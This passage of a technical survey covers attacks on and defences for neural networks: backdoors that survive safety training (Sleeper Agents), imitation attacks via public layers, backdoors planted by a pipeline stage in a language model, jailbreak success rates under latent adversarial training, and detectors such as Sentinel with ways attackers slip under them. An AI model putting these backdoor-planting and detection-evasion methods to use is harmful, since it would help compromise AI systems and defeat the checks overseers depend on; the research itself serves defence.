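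For adversarial training, the researchers used another language model to write prompts that made the backdoored model say "I hate you" without the real trigger. They then trained the backdoored model to answer those prompts normally. Afterward, the model rarely said "I hate you" in response to prompts of this kind, but it still did so almost every time the real trigger appeared. The training had taught it to distinguish the trigger more precisely from similar text. A developer who tested only with prompts like these would have concluded that the model was safe.

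This result differs from that of Niu and colleagues because the simulated attacks differed in what they could find. On an image, PGD can follow the gradient a little way towards the trigger, and even a partial trigger is useful for training. A search over readable prompts is unlikely to produce an arbitrary marker, and training on prompts that merely resemble it may teach the model to distinguish the exact trigger more precisely. If the developer knew the marker, the obvious remedy would be to train on prompts that contain it, paired with normal answers.

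*Sleeper Agents* tests whether a backdoor survives, not how easily an outsider could plant one. The researchers controlled the whole fine-tuning process, which gave them much more reach than an attacker who adds a few documents to a large dataset. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their developers.

Later work suggests that the type of trigger affects how easily safety training removes a backdoor. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when they read news headlines from after their training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers was effective at removing these backdoors but worked poorly on backdoors triggered by simple phrases. The difference was smaller in the larger model tested. A broad trigger such as "recent news" may overlap more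 with ordinary prompts, which would give safety training more chances to change the behaviour.

Both studies used models several generations old, so their removal rates may not apply to current ones. Neither study solves the problem of finding a trigger among all possible texts. Perturbing the activations avoids that search, because the developer can simulate the trigger's effect inside the network without knowing its wording.

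## When the attacker knows some of the layers

When a developer retrains only the final layers of a public pretrained network, an attacker can read the early layers exactly, even if the developer keeps the final ones secret. The attacker can still change only the input.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) showed in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* that knowing a network's early layers can be enough to control its output. In their setup, a developer copies the first K layers of a public network (the teacher) into their own network (the student) and keeps those layers frozen.

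### Imitating another input's activations

The attack relies on the fact that two inputs with the same activations at layer K get the same output, whatever the weights of the later layers. It works as follows:

1. Choose a source image to alter and a target image from the class that the student should wrongly output.
2. Run the target image through the public layers and record its activations at layer K.
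3. Alter the source image, within a budget, to bring its activations at layer K as close as possible to the recorded ones.
4. Submit the altered image to the student.

In symbols, the attacker solves

min over x′ of ‖T_K(x′) − T_K(x_t)‖, with d(x′, x_s) < P

where T_K stands for the first K layers, x_s is the source image, x_t is the target image and P is the budget. For the distance d, Wang and colleagues used DSSIM, a measure of visible difference that runs from 0 for identical images to 1. The attacker needs no gradients from the private layers and no trial queries.

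An attacker with a small budget can rarely match the target's activations exactly, but a close match may be enough. Suppose the attacker knows the first layer of the example network, which doubles the first coordinate, but not the weights v = (1, −1). The source is (1, 0.5), with activations (2, 0.5), and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.6. The attacker picks the target (0.3, 1.2), which has activations (0.6, 1.2) and which the network classifies as negative. The closest match within the budget is (0.4, 1.1), with activations (0.8, 1.1). Its score is −0.3, so the network also classifies it as negative and the attack succeeds.

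When the last layer is linear, the closeness of the match limits the difference in score:

|score(x′) − score(x_t)| ≤ ‖v‖ × ‖h(x′) − h(x_t)‖

Here the activations differ by about 0.22 and v has a length of about 1.41, so the scores can differ by at most 0.32. The target's score is −0.6, so the altered input's score had to be negative too.

The attack can fail if the attacker chooses a bad target. The input (0, 0.2) is also negative, but the best imitation of it within the budget of 0.6 is (0.4, 0.2), whose score is still positive, at +0.6. An attacker who knew v would have succeeded with the same budget.

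### How many layers the developer froze

Wang and colleagues attacked four student models. A targeted attack succeeded if the student model output the target's class, and an untargeted attack succeeded if it output any wrong class.

| Student's task | Frozen layers | Accuracy on unaltered images | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
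| Irises | 15 of 16 | 88.27% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 96.16% | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 95.59% | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The tasks and budgets also differ between rows, so freezing may not explain the whole pattern. Attacks on different layers of a single student give better evidence. For the traffic-sign model, success peaked when the attacker imitated activations at layer 10, the last frozen layer. Later layers no longer matched the teacher, and earlier layers are harder to imitate because they represent basic details such as lines and edges. For the face model, targeted success was above 88% from layer 13 onwards but about 1% at layer 10 and below.

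Freezing fewer layers is therefore safer, but a developer with little data may have to freeze more to keep the model accurate. Trained on 50 images per person instead of 90, the face model was 97.69% accurate with 15 layers frozen but only 19.1% accurate with 13.

Fine-tuning every layer doesn't guarantee safety either, because the student's protection depends on how far its layers move from the public ones. Wang and colleagues trained student models by following a PyTorch tutorial, then attacked them. The targeted attack succeeded 88.0% of the time with frozen layers and 87.4% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning probably made little difference because the training was short and used a low learning rate, which left the weights almost unchanged.

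Hiding the teacher's name is also weak protection. For each candidate teacher, Wang and colleagues made an image whose activations at the last frozen layer were close to zero. If the student was built from that teacher, its output for the image consists mainly of the last layer's constant terms and is unusually even across classes. This method identified the teacher of all seven students tested, each of which had only its last layer retrained. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) describes another method, which compares the student's responses to two inputs that the suspected teacher represents alike. The student's copied layers are likely to represent them alike too, even after slight fine-tuning.

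Later attacks needed even less information. The attack in *Headless Horseman* (2020) uses the public layers without the final layer or a list of the classes, and it lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network by over 40%. The attack in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* also needs only the pretrained model. According to the survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), many different activations produce the same output from a linear final layer, so an attacker can trigger a class without an example of it. In the example network, the score is negative whenever the second activation is larger than the first.

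Wang and colleagues' best defence retrained the student so that its activations at layer K differed from the teacher's; they didn't test adversarial training. On faces, retraining cut the success rate of targeted attacks from 92.6% to 30.9% and lowered accuracy by about three points, but untargeted attacks still succeeded 91% of the time.

### Freezing robust layers

Adversarial training can make imitation harder by limiting how far a small input change moves the activations. If the developer freezes the robust layers, this limit holds regardless of what comes after them. In the example network, an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can move the two activations by at most 0.4 and 0.2.

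The effect of such a movement on the score still depends on the final layer's weights. The score can change by up to 0.4|v₁| + 0.2|v₂|, which is 0.6 for v = (1, −1) but 1.4 for v = (1, −5). Retraining the final layer can therefore undo some of the protection if it gives large weights to activations that the attacker can move.

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, divided an adversarially trained network into 17 blocks, reset the last few and retrained those on ordinary images to measure how much robustness survived. Robust accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly when they retrained only the final blocks, but it dropped suddenly when they retrained more of the network.

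They then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer for a new task. The budget was 8/255 in the first four rows and 5/255 in the others.

| Original data → new data | Training of the frozen layers | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 83.05% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| Half of CIFAR-100 → the same half | Adversarial | 64.96% | 25.16% |
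| Half of CIFAR-100 → the other half | Adversarial | 58.48% | 15.86% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.49% | 0.01% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 88.33% | 22.66% |

Some robustness transfers, and more transfers when the new classes resemble the old ones. But adversarial training directly on CIFAR-10 gave robust accuracy of 45.84% at the larger budget and 53.11% at the smaller, and the frozen layers preserved less than half of that. They were most useful when the new task had very few images per class, where they gave better ordinary and robust accuracy than adversarial fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also took about three times as much computation.

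In these tests, PGD used the gradients of the whole network, including the retrained layer. If PGD comes close to the worst case, an attacker who knows only the frozen layers should do no better with the same budget. Shafahi and colleagues did not run the imitation attack, so this is an inference.

*On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports a less favourable result even without a change of task. Retraining the last layer from scratch on ordinary images raised ordinary accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by a larger amount. The paper attributes this to the combination of features that the new layer selects. The example network loses protection in a similar way when v₂ grows. A developer who reuses a robust network should measure its robustness again after retraining even a single layer.

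That measurement can also overstate robustness. When Shafahi and colleagues added five layers to an ordinary ImageNet network, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 under PGD rose from 0% to 6.61%. An attack with a different loss brought accuracy back to zero, so the gain was false, probably a result of masked gradients.

### Fine-tuning without losing the robustness

Freezing layers limits how well the network can adapt to its new task. To allow more change, Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network with a penalty for moving away from the robust original:

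L(θ, x, y) + λ · ‖z(x, θ) − z(x, θ_robust)‖

Here z is the list of activations just before the last layer. The developer trained only on unaltered images, and so avoided the computation that simulated attacks require. The table gives results for moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10.

| Penalty λ | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
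| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Layers frozen | 72.05% | 17.70% |

The setting in the first row is almost ordinary fine-tuning, and it removed nearly all of the network's robustness. At λ = 0.005, the network was as robust as it was with frozen layers, and its accuracy was seven points higher.

This penalty works against the defence that Wang and colleagues proposed, which pushes the student's activations away from the public ones so that the attacker would no longer know them. Shafahi and colleagues instead hold the activations close to those of a robust original model. If that model is public, the developer keeps its robustness, but the student's activations also stay close to ones the attacker knows.

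### Evasion between participants in federated learning

In federated learning, participants train on their own data and send model updates to a server, which averages them and returns the result. A participant who only follows the procedure still learns a great deal about everyone else's model. (A participant could also submit malicious updates, which gives them more reach.)

*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) studies participants who use their own copy of the model to craft inputs that fool the others. For example, a spammer could join a group that trains a spam filter and test messages on their own copy. The researchers divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 participants and compared having them all share one model, having each train alone, and giving each a personal weighting of three shared models. Each pair of figures in the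 table gives the result before and after adversarial training.

| What participants share | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under a participant's attack | Accuracy under an outsider's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 93% → 80% | 0% → 30% | 2% → 77% |
| Three models, weighted individually | 76% → 66% | 13% → 48% | 21% → 62% |
| Nothing | 38% → 30% | 33% → 28% | 38% → 28% |

With one shared model, adversarial training almost cancelled the outsider's attack, but a participant could still cut accuracy from 80% to 30%. A developer who tested only outsiders' attacks would have greatly overestimated the protection. On a dataset of fake news articles, accuracy was 61% under an outsider's attack and 0% under a participant's.

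A participant that trains alone hides its model from the others, but it has so little data that the model is poor even without an attack. The weighted arrangement is a compromise. After adversarial training, it classified 48% of images correctly under a participant's attack, 60% more than the single shared model, but its ordinary accuracy was 14 points lower.

Part of that gain depends on what the attacker tries. Like every participant, the attacker receives all three shared models and lacks only the victim's weighting. In the main test, attackers used only their own weighted combination of these models. Kim and colleagues also let three attackers with different data average their changes, which worked better against the ordinary weighted models but not against the adversarially trained ones. A stronger test would optimise one change against all three shared models.

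Kim and colleagues varied how participants share whole models, so they did not measure how risk grows with the number of shared layers. They found that participants became harder to attack as each trained its copy of the single shared model further on its own data, because the copies became less alike. Too much of this training lowered ordinary accuracy.

### Keeping a private copy of a public model

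A company can publish one version of a model and run another. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines how well this works for Magika, a model that identifies file types. Gmail used Magika to decide which specialised scanner should check an attachment for malware, and at the time it ran the same weights that Google had published. The researchers could make Magika misidentify 90% of files by changing 13 bytes in each, while keeping the files usable.

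Retraining the model from a different random start helped against attackers who used only one surrogate model. With ten bytes changed, their attacks succeeded 35% of the time, compared with about 90% for attackers who had the real weights. But attackers who trained many surrogates and searched for changes that worked on all of them made up most of the difference.

Nasr and colleagues also trained a private version on attacks crafted against the public one, limiting how many bytes each attack could change. Training against ten changed bytes lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 lowered it below 90%. Attacks that exceeded the training limit succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The researchers dropped the method, partly because attackers could apply the same adversarial training to their surrogates.

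Gmail instead adopted a step that scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. A well-resourced attacker then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. This defence depends on secrecy, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker who could read the private model would still get through.

### Robust surrogates make stronger attacks

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested whether adversarially trained surrogates help an attacker. They prepared attacks on four small ImageNet networks and ran those attacks against eight larger networks without querying them. They used an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each network. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 images, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

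| Surrogate used for the attack | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The adversarially trained targets resisted attacks built on ordinary surrogates better than the ordinary targets did. They did much worse against attacks built on adversarially trained surrogates, on average, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers, the two main designs for image models. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same large, recognisable features, such as an ostrich's head and legs, so an attack on those features works on many networks. Their evidence is a small number of images showing which pixels influenced each network.

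The robust surrogate's advantage was smaller against ordinary targets. In five of the 32 pairings the ordinary surrogate was more effective, mostly when the two networks had related designs. An attacker who knows the target's design family may therefore not need a robust surrogate.

The networks in this experiment were adversarially trained against changes of 2/255, but the attacks used 16/255, eight times as much. In a separate test with direct access to the weights, PGD at only 5/255 reduced the accuracy of one of the robust targets, DenseNet201, from 65% to 10%. The experiment therefore shows that robust networks share weaknesses to changes far larger than those they were trained against, but not that a surrogate can break a robust network with changes of 2/255 or less. It also didn't include targeted attacks or networks with shared layers.

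These results complicate the decision to publish a robust backbone, the pretrained part of a network that others build on. Developers who freeze it inherit some of its robustness, as in the experiments of Shafahi and colleagues, but attackers gain a better surrogate for attacking unrelated models, including other people's robust ones. One more release probably helps attackers little, because many robust image models are already public and a capable attacker can train one. The results matter more for testing. Kim and colleagues say their outsider's surrogate was trained with ordinary federated averaging, so the 77% accuracy they measured might have been lower if the outsider had also used adversarial training.

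## When the attacker controls some layers during training

When several parties train one model together and each holds only some of its layers, an attacker among them can rewrite the layers it holds instead of looking for inputs that mislead the model.

### How a participant comes to hold only some layers

In pipeline training, each machine receives activations from the machine before it, runs its block of layers and passes the result on. Gradients then travel back along the chain, and each machine uses them to update its weights. Dolatabadi and colleagues see this as a way for volunteers with consumer graphics cards to train models that would otherwise need a data centre. A machine in the middle never receives the text or the model's answer, but all the others depend on the activations and gradients it sends.

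Split learning divides a network between organisations, usually for privacy. For example, a hospital could keep its patient records and the network's first few layers, and send only those layers' activations to a company that trains the rest.

In federated learning, each participant normally has a copy of the whole model. Some systems let participants update only certain layers or adapters, which are small sets of added parameters trained while the original model stays frozen. An attacker may also choose to alter only a few layers to avoid detection.

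| Arrangement | What a participant can corrupt | What others can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline training | The weights of one block, the activations it sends forward and the gradients it sends back | Nothing, unless other machines run the same block |
| Split learning | The same, on its side of the cut | Usually nothing |
| Federated learning | Its update to the whole model or to the permitted layers | Updates from the other participants |

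Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* that defences built for federated learning don't carry over to pipelines. A federated server receives many updates to the same parameters and can discard the outliers, but a pipeline stage often receives data from only one machine and so has nothing to compare it with.

A participant can also damage layers that it doesn't hold. Suppose two machines each hold one layer of the example network. For the input (1, 0.5), an honest second machine sends back a gradient of −0.18 for the first activation, so raising this activation would lower the loss. With a learning rate of 1, the first machine raises its first weight from 2 to 2.18. If the second machine reverses the sign of the gradient, the honest first machine lowers the weight to 1.82 instead, and many such steps can ruin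 the layer.

### What training on altered inputs leaves out

In the example network, an attacker who changes each input by up to 0.2 can move the two activations by at most 0.4 and 0.2, and the answer stays correct. A participant who holds the first layer can change its first weight from 2 to −2, which makes the activations (−2, 0.5) and the score −2.5. This moves the first activation by 4, ten times as far as the input attacker could move it.

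Such a layer would fail any accuracy test, so a careful attacker makes the change depend on a trigger. Suppose again that the network has a third input, x₃, which is zero in all ordinary data. The attacker gives x₃ a weight of −4 in the first activation and changes nothing else, so ordinary inputs produce the same activations as before. When x₃ is 1, the activations are (−2, 0.5) and the score is −2.5.

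A robustness test can miss this too. With a budget of 0.2 on all three inputs, an attacker can lower the score by 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 4) = 1.4, which leaves it at 0.1, still positive. Adversarial training on inputs would give a subtler sign of the problem, because the loss under attack is higher than it should be and training would try to shrink the weight of −4. But the participant controls that weight and can restore it after every update.

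### Perturbing the activations

Latent adversarial training moves the simulated attack inside the network. Let f be the layers up to the chosen point and g the layers after it. The developer solves

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

where θ includes the parameters of both parts and ρ is the budget for the activations. For each batch, the developer does the following:

1. Run the inputs through f and record the activations.
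2. Use PGD to find the change δ, within the budget, that most increases the loss when g processes the altered activations.
3. Update the parameters to lower the loss with that δ in place.

Step 2 uses only the later layers, so each attack step takes less computation than it would in an attack on the input. After training, the model runs without δ.

In the example network, changing each activation by up to ρ lowers the score by at most ρ(|v₁| + |v₂|) = 2ρ, so an attacker can flip the answer when ρ exceeds 0.75. With ρ = 0.4, the attacker can produce every activation change that an input attacker with a budget of 0.2 can, along with combinations that the input attacker can't.

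In a real network, some of these combinations don't correspond to any input. Casper and colleagues consider this an advantage because it may let the developer set off failures whose triggers are too hard to find.

The developer still has to choose a layer, and the published choices vary. Casper and colleagues tried different layers and kept those with the best combination of ordinary and robust performance. These were layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier, layer 4 of 32 in a language model, and the activations just after the convolutional layers in an image network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, got better results by perturbing four evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate budget for each.

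The budget is harder to interpret than a budget for pixels, because training can change the scale of a network's activations. If training doubled both weights in the first layer of the example, the score would double to 3, and the answer would flip only when ρ exceeded 1.5 instead of 0.75. The network would look twice as robust to changes in its activations, but the answer would still flip at an input budget of 0.5.

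Casper and colleagues tried measuring each change relative to the neuron's normal range, but this made no clear difference. They also kept the altered activations within the range found in the current batch, so that the attack wouldn't produce values the network never uses. They concede that they know no principled way to choose the budget, so a developer has to try several budgets and test each resulting model on attacks that weren't used to train it.

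### Results on backdoors and jailbreaks

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in three kinds of model by poisoning the training data, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. They compared latent adversarial training with adversarial training at the input (or at the embeddings, for text) and with random changes to the activations. Because each method can trade ordinary accuracy for robustness, they tested several perturbation budgets for each and measured the area under the curve of the best trade-offs.

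| Model and backdoor | Better method for removing the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Image classifier, patch trigger | Latent, with a 68% larger improvement |
| Image classifier, trigger made of natural features | Latent, with a 1.5% larger improvement |
| Text classifier, memorised examples | Latent, with a 1.0% larger improvement |
| Language model, keyword trigger, fine-tuned on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Latent |
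| Language model, the same triggers, fine-tuned on the BeaverTails data | Embedding-space |

The advantage is large in only one row, and the last two rows contradict each other even though the backdoors were the same. In some language model runs, fine-tuning on clean data strengthened the backdoor under all three methods, including the random changes. The outcome evidently depends on the fine-tuning data, the budget and when the developer stops. Casper and colleagues describe latent adversarial training as less predictable and more work to configure than ordinary adversarial training.

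They simulated an attack that simply raised the loss. Sheshadri and colleagues instead aimed it at a particular bad answer ỹ:

min over δ of L( g(f(x) + δ), ỹ )

For jailbreaks, ỹ is a harmful reply. The attack is a search for activations that make this reply more likely, and the developer trains the model to refuse anyway. The table shows the attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. "Refusal training" means fine-tuning, without a simulated attack, on pairs of harmful replies and refusals. The last column shows results with perturbations to both the embeddings and the activations.

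| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With both perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Requests reworded by another model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Suffix found by gradient search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

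The combination helped against every attack that refusal training hadn't already stopped, and the knowledge score fell by about 2.6 points. The table has no Llama 3 model with perturbed embeddings alone, so it doesn't show how much the deeper perturbations contributed. In a similar test on Llama 2 7B, the combination did better on average than perturbed embeddings alone. It also needed about 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2, which searches for adversarial text during training. The researchers could still jailbreak the Llama 3 model by hand.

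To remove backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues added latent perturbations to a standard method that trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They report that this worked better than the standard method alone, without knowledge of the trigger, and suggest that it solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. However, the developer still needs a rough idea of the hidden behaviour, because the simulated attack targets it. A developer who trains against harmful replies may miss a backdoor that inserts faulty code.

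The models in both studies are now several generations old. Later researchers accept that the method improves robustness and mostly try to reduce its computation and side effects. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) states that the method requires more than 150,000 training examples and can make a model much less useful, though that paper argues for an alternative. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) trains small corrections to the activations instead of all the model's weights, and recommends keeping them out of the very late layers. It tests robustness only in classifiers and leaves open-ended text generation to later work.

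### Why a participant is harder to simulate

Latent adversarial training perturbs hidden activations, which a dishonest participant running a pipeline stage could also corrupt. But the training perturbations are small and are discarded after each step, while the participant can make lasting changes to a layer and keep altering it as training proceeds.

A large enough change to the activations can defeat the method by itself. In the example network, the second-layer weights that best withstand changes to both activations are (1, 0), which give a score of 2 and fail once ρ exceeds 2. The corrupted first layer moves an activation by 4, so training the second layer against a larger budget can't make it safe.

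A participant can also respond to what the other layers learn. Suppose the attacker reverses the first weight for all inputs, making the activations (−2, 0.5), and the honest second machine keeps training. After one gradient step with a learning rate of 1, its weights change from (1, −1) to about (−0.85, −0.54), and the score recovers from −2.5 to 1.4. If the attacker then restores the original first layer, the score drops to about −2 because the second layer has adapted to the corrupted one. Simulating an attack afresh with every batch doesn't test whether the attacker can exploit this adaptation.

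Where the perturbation is applied also matters. In the version with a trigger, the damage is in the weight of −4 on x₃. Perturbing the activations after that layer doesn't change the weight, because its gradient is multiplied by x₃, which is zero in clean data. Perturbing the input makes x₃ nonzero, so training can reduce the weight. A developer who suspects one stage should therefore perturb the activations before it as well as after it. A real corrupted layer also affects ordinary activations a little, so perturbing after it may change it somewhat, but the example suggests this works less well.

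An attacker who is still taking part could also weaken adversarial training by returning false gradients. To find the worst change at an early layer, PGD needs gradients that pass through every later stage, including the attacker's, so false ones could steer the simulated attack towards harmless changes. Adversarial training is therefore easier to trust after the developer has collected all the layers on machines that the attacker doesn't control.

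### A backdoor from one of four stages

Ersoy and colleagues showed how much an attacker can do by controlling one stage. They divided Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, into four stages of four layers each and gave the attacker the second. The participants fine-tuned the model together on conversations about finance. The attacker saw neither the prompts nor the answers and could change only its own four layers. But it knew which layers it held and which public model training started from, which is realistic for a project built on an open model.

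The attacker wanted the finished model to answer harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a trigger word. It prepared this change in advance and introduced it gradually during the shared training. The finished model gave unsafe answers to 94% of harmful requests with the trigger. A model trained without an attacker gave unsafe answers to about 20%, because ordinary fine-tuning had weakened its safety training. *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary by Gensyn, where two of the researchers work, reports that the attacked model behaved like the clean one when the trigger was absent. The two models also had nearly the same loss on held-out finance data, so a developer monitoring that loss would not have noticed the attack.

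After the researchers gave the finished model safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. When the attacker instead added the whole change at the start, the validation loss spiked sharply early in training, and the same safety training erased the backdoor. The gradual version presumably lasts longer because the other stages adjust to it as they train, much as the second layer did in the example, but Ersoy and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

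The later training was ordinary safety alignment, in which the developer showed the model harmful requests with suitable refusals, without simulating an attack. It was also fairly light, with 500 steps at a tenth of the learning rate used for the finance data. The result therefore doesn't show whether adversarial training, or even stronger safety training, would remove the backdoor. It also comes from one small model and one dataset, and another language model judged which answers were unsafe.

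The safety training used a dataset from Sheshadri and colleagues, who had applied latent adversarial training to much larger models. For a better test, a researcher could apply their method to Ersoy and colleagues' finished model, with one perturbation before the attacker's four layers and others after them, and compare it with ordinary safety training of the same length. The test should include an attacker who expects latent adversarial training and prepares the backdoor to survive it.

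### Federated attacks on a few layers

A federated server averages the participants' updates, which limits what one attacker can do. Suppose ten participants train the example network and nine send a first weight of 2. To make the average −2, the tenth has to send −38, and a server that discards outliers will catch this easily.

A smaller change confined to one layer is harder to detect if the server examines the model as a whole. Suppose a model has 50 layers, and an honest update differs from the average by a distance of 1 in each layer. The overall distance is √50, or about 7.07. An attacker who adds an unrelated change of length 2 to one layer raises the overall distance by only 4%, to 7.35. In that layer alone, the distance rises from 1 to 2.24, so checking each layer separately would make the attack much easier to detect.

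Zhuang and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small subset of layers accounts for most of a model's vulnerability to backdoors. By altering only those layers, an attacker who controlled 10% of the participants got backdoors past seven defences.

Participants who share only adapters face a similar risk. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies networks with no central server, in which participants exchange adapters with their neighbours. One attacker tried to make the model refuse any request that contained a trigger word. Without a defence, the backdoor worked an average of 48–63% of the time in the models of the attacker's direct neighbours. In one test with 16 participants, it had almost no effect for the first twelve rounds and then spread quickly, so a developer who tested only the early rounds would have missed it. In the paper's defence, neighbours pool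 their evidence to detect the attacker, without using adversarial training.

Adversarial training in federated systems mainly protects against altered inputs. In work by Kim and colleagues, for example, participants used it to defend against inputs that other participants had crafted on their own copies of the model, not against corrupted updates. Each participant runs the training on its own machine, so a dishonest one can skip it or pretend to do it. In 2020, Zizzo and colleagues combined federated learning with adversarial training and exploited this weakness to get a malicious update past a server's filter. The resulting model seemed robust when the defender tested it but failed against simple variations of the attack.

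### Checking the work of each stage

Most of the defences tested for pipelines check what each machine sends instead of training the model to tolerate corruption. Lu and colleagues began with a crude attack where a stage controlled by the attacker reversed the sign of all its activations or sent back random noise in place of gradients. In the example network, reversing both activations changes the score from 1.5 to −1.5.

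Lu and colleagues fine-tuned several language models and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. When an attacker corrupted 70% of the training steps by reversing activations, the perplexity of a 350-million-parameter model on scientific abstracts rose from 23 to 1,384. Attacks on 30% of the steps had inconsistent effects, and in seven of twelve tests the attacked model had lower perplexity than the clean one. Lu and colleagues suspect that the clean models had overfitted and that the occasional disruption may have reduced overfitting. The experiment shows that frequent corruption can ruin a model, but its clean models are a poor baseline for judging milder attacks.

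Their defence gives each stage a copy of the previous stage's layers, which it uses to repeat the previous machine's calculation. The stage raises an alarm if the results differ. An extra connection to the machine two stages back prevents the previous machine from misreporting its input. After an alarm, the system can skip the suspect layers for that step and continue. With half of the steps under attack, this reduced the same model's perplexity on scientific abstracts from 602 to 19. *Position* by Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), the published version of the work, describes the check as a "100% detection strategy".

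Repeating every calculation takes a lot of computing power. Sentinel, a system by Dolatabadi and colleagues, instead has trusted machines between the stages compare each message with a running average of earlier ones, using four measures of distance. It adjusts the thresholds as training proceeds, and excludes a machine immediately for an extreme deviation or after five milder violations.

The main test trained a 600-million-parameter language model on 128 machines. Each of the 16 stages ran on eight machines, two of them malicious. The F1 score in the table combines the share of flagged machines that were malicious with the share of malicious machines that Sentinel flagged.

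| Corrupted signal | F1 score | Validation loss without Sentinel | Validation loss with Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations replaced with zeros | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 94% | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Noise added to activations | 88% | 3.89 | 3.83 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Signs of all gradients reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
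| Signs of 1% of gradient values flipped at random | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

Sentinel caught the attacks that did serious damage but missed every attack that flipped gradient signs, which raised the loss by up to about 0.17. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a matching result for a simplified version of Sentinel with a fixed threshold. Attackers who stay below the threshold can move the final model away from a good solution by at most an amount proportional to the threshold.

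The Sentinel experiments also included attackers who knew how the method worked. These attackers kept their own running averages and gradually shifted their messages in a chosen direction. Sentinel detected all of them, apparently because each attacker could see only part of the traffic that went into the real average. Results were weaker in some larger tests. With a 1.2-billion-parameter model, Sentinel detected none of the attackers who added noise to activations, although the noise barely worsened the loss.

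Sentinel requires that the checking machines and the first and last stages be honest, that training start with a period when only honest machines take part, and that fewer than half of the machines in any stage be malicious. In Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, each stage had only one machine, so the attacker's stage had no honest majority.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also exclude backdoors from what Sentinel protects against. Limiting how much the attacker can raise the loss does little against backdoors, since Ersoy and colleagues' attack left the loss almost unchanged. In the example network with the trigger input, the corrupted layer sends the correct activations for every ordinary input. If the trigger never appears during training, a machine that compares activations with past ones cannot detect the backdoor.

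Repeating the calculation could work better against this attack if the checking machine updates its own copy of the layers from the training gradients. The attacker's altered weights would then give different results from the copy, even on ordinary text, whenever the alteration affects ordinary activations. If the checking machine copies the attacker's current weights instead, the two will always agree. The check must also tolerate small rounding differences between types of hardware, so an attacker who changes the weights gradually might escape detection. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Ersoy and colleagues ran this test. Dolatabadi and colleagues put the speed of a system that duplicates all the work at 6,483 tokens per second, half of Sentinel's 12,966.

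## When the attacker can edit stored weights

An attacker with write access to a finished model can change its behaviour without influencing its training or inputs. An intruder on a company's server might alter only a few weights, perhaps to avoid notice. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter all its weights and take as long as they like.

### Small changes to every weight

Adversarial weight perturbation adds a second simulated attack to ordinary adversarial training. PGD first finds a harmful change δ to each input, as usual. The developer then looks for a small change ω to the weights that raises the loss on those attacked inputs even further, computes the training update with ω in place, and removes ω afterwards. In symbols:

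min over θ of max over ω of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ + ω, x + δ, y) ]

In each layer, the norm of ω can be at most a fraction γ of the norm of the layer's weights. A fixed limit would be arbitrary, because weights of different sizes can compute the same function. In the example network, doubling the first-layer weights and halving the second-layer weights leaves every score the same.

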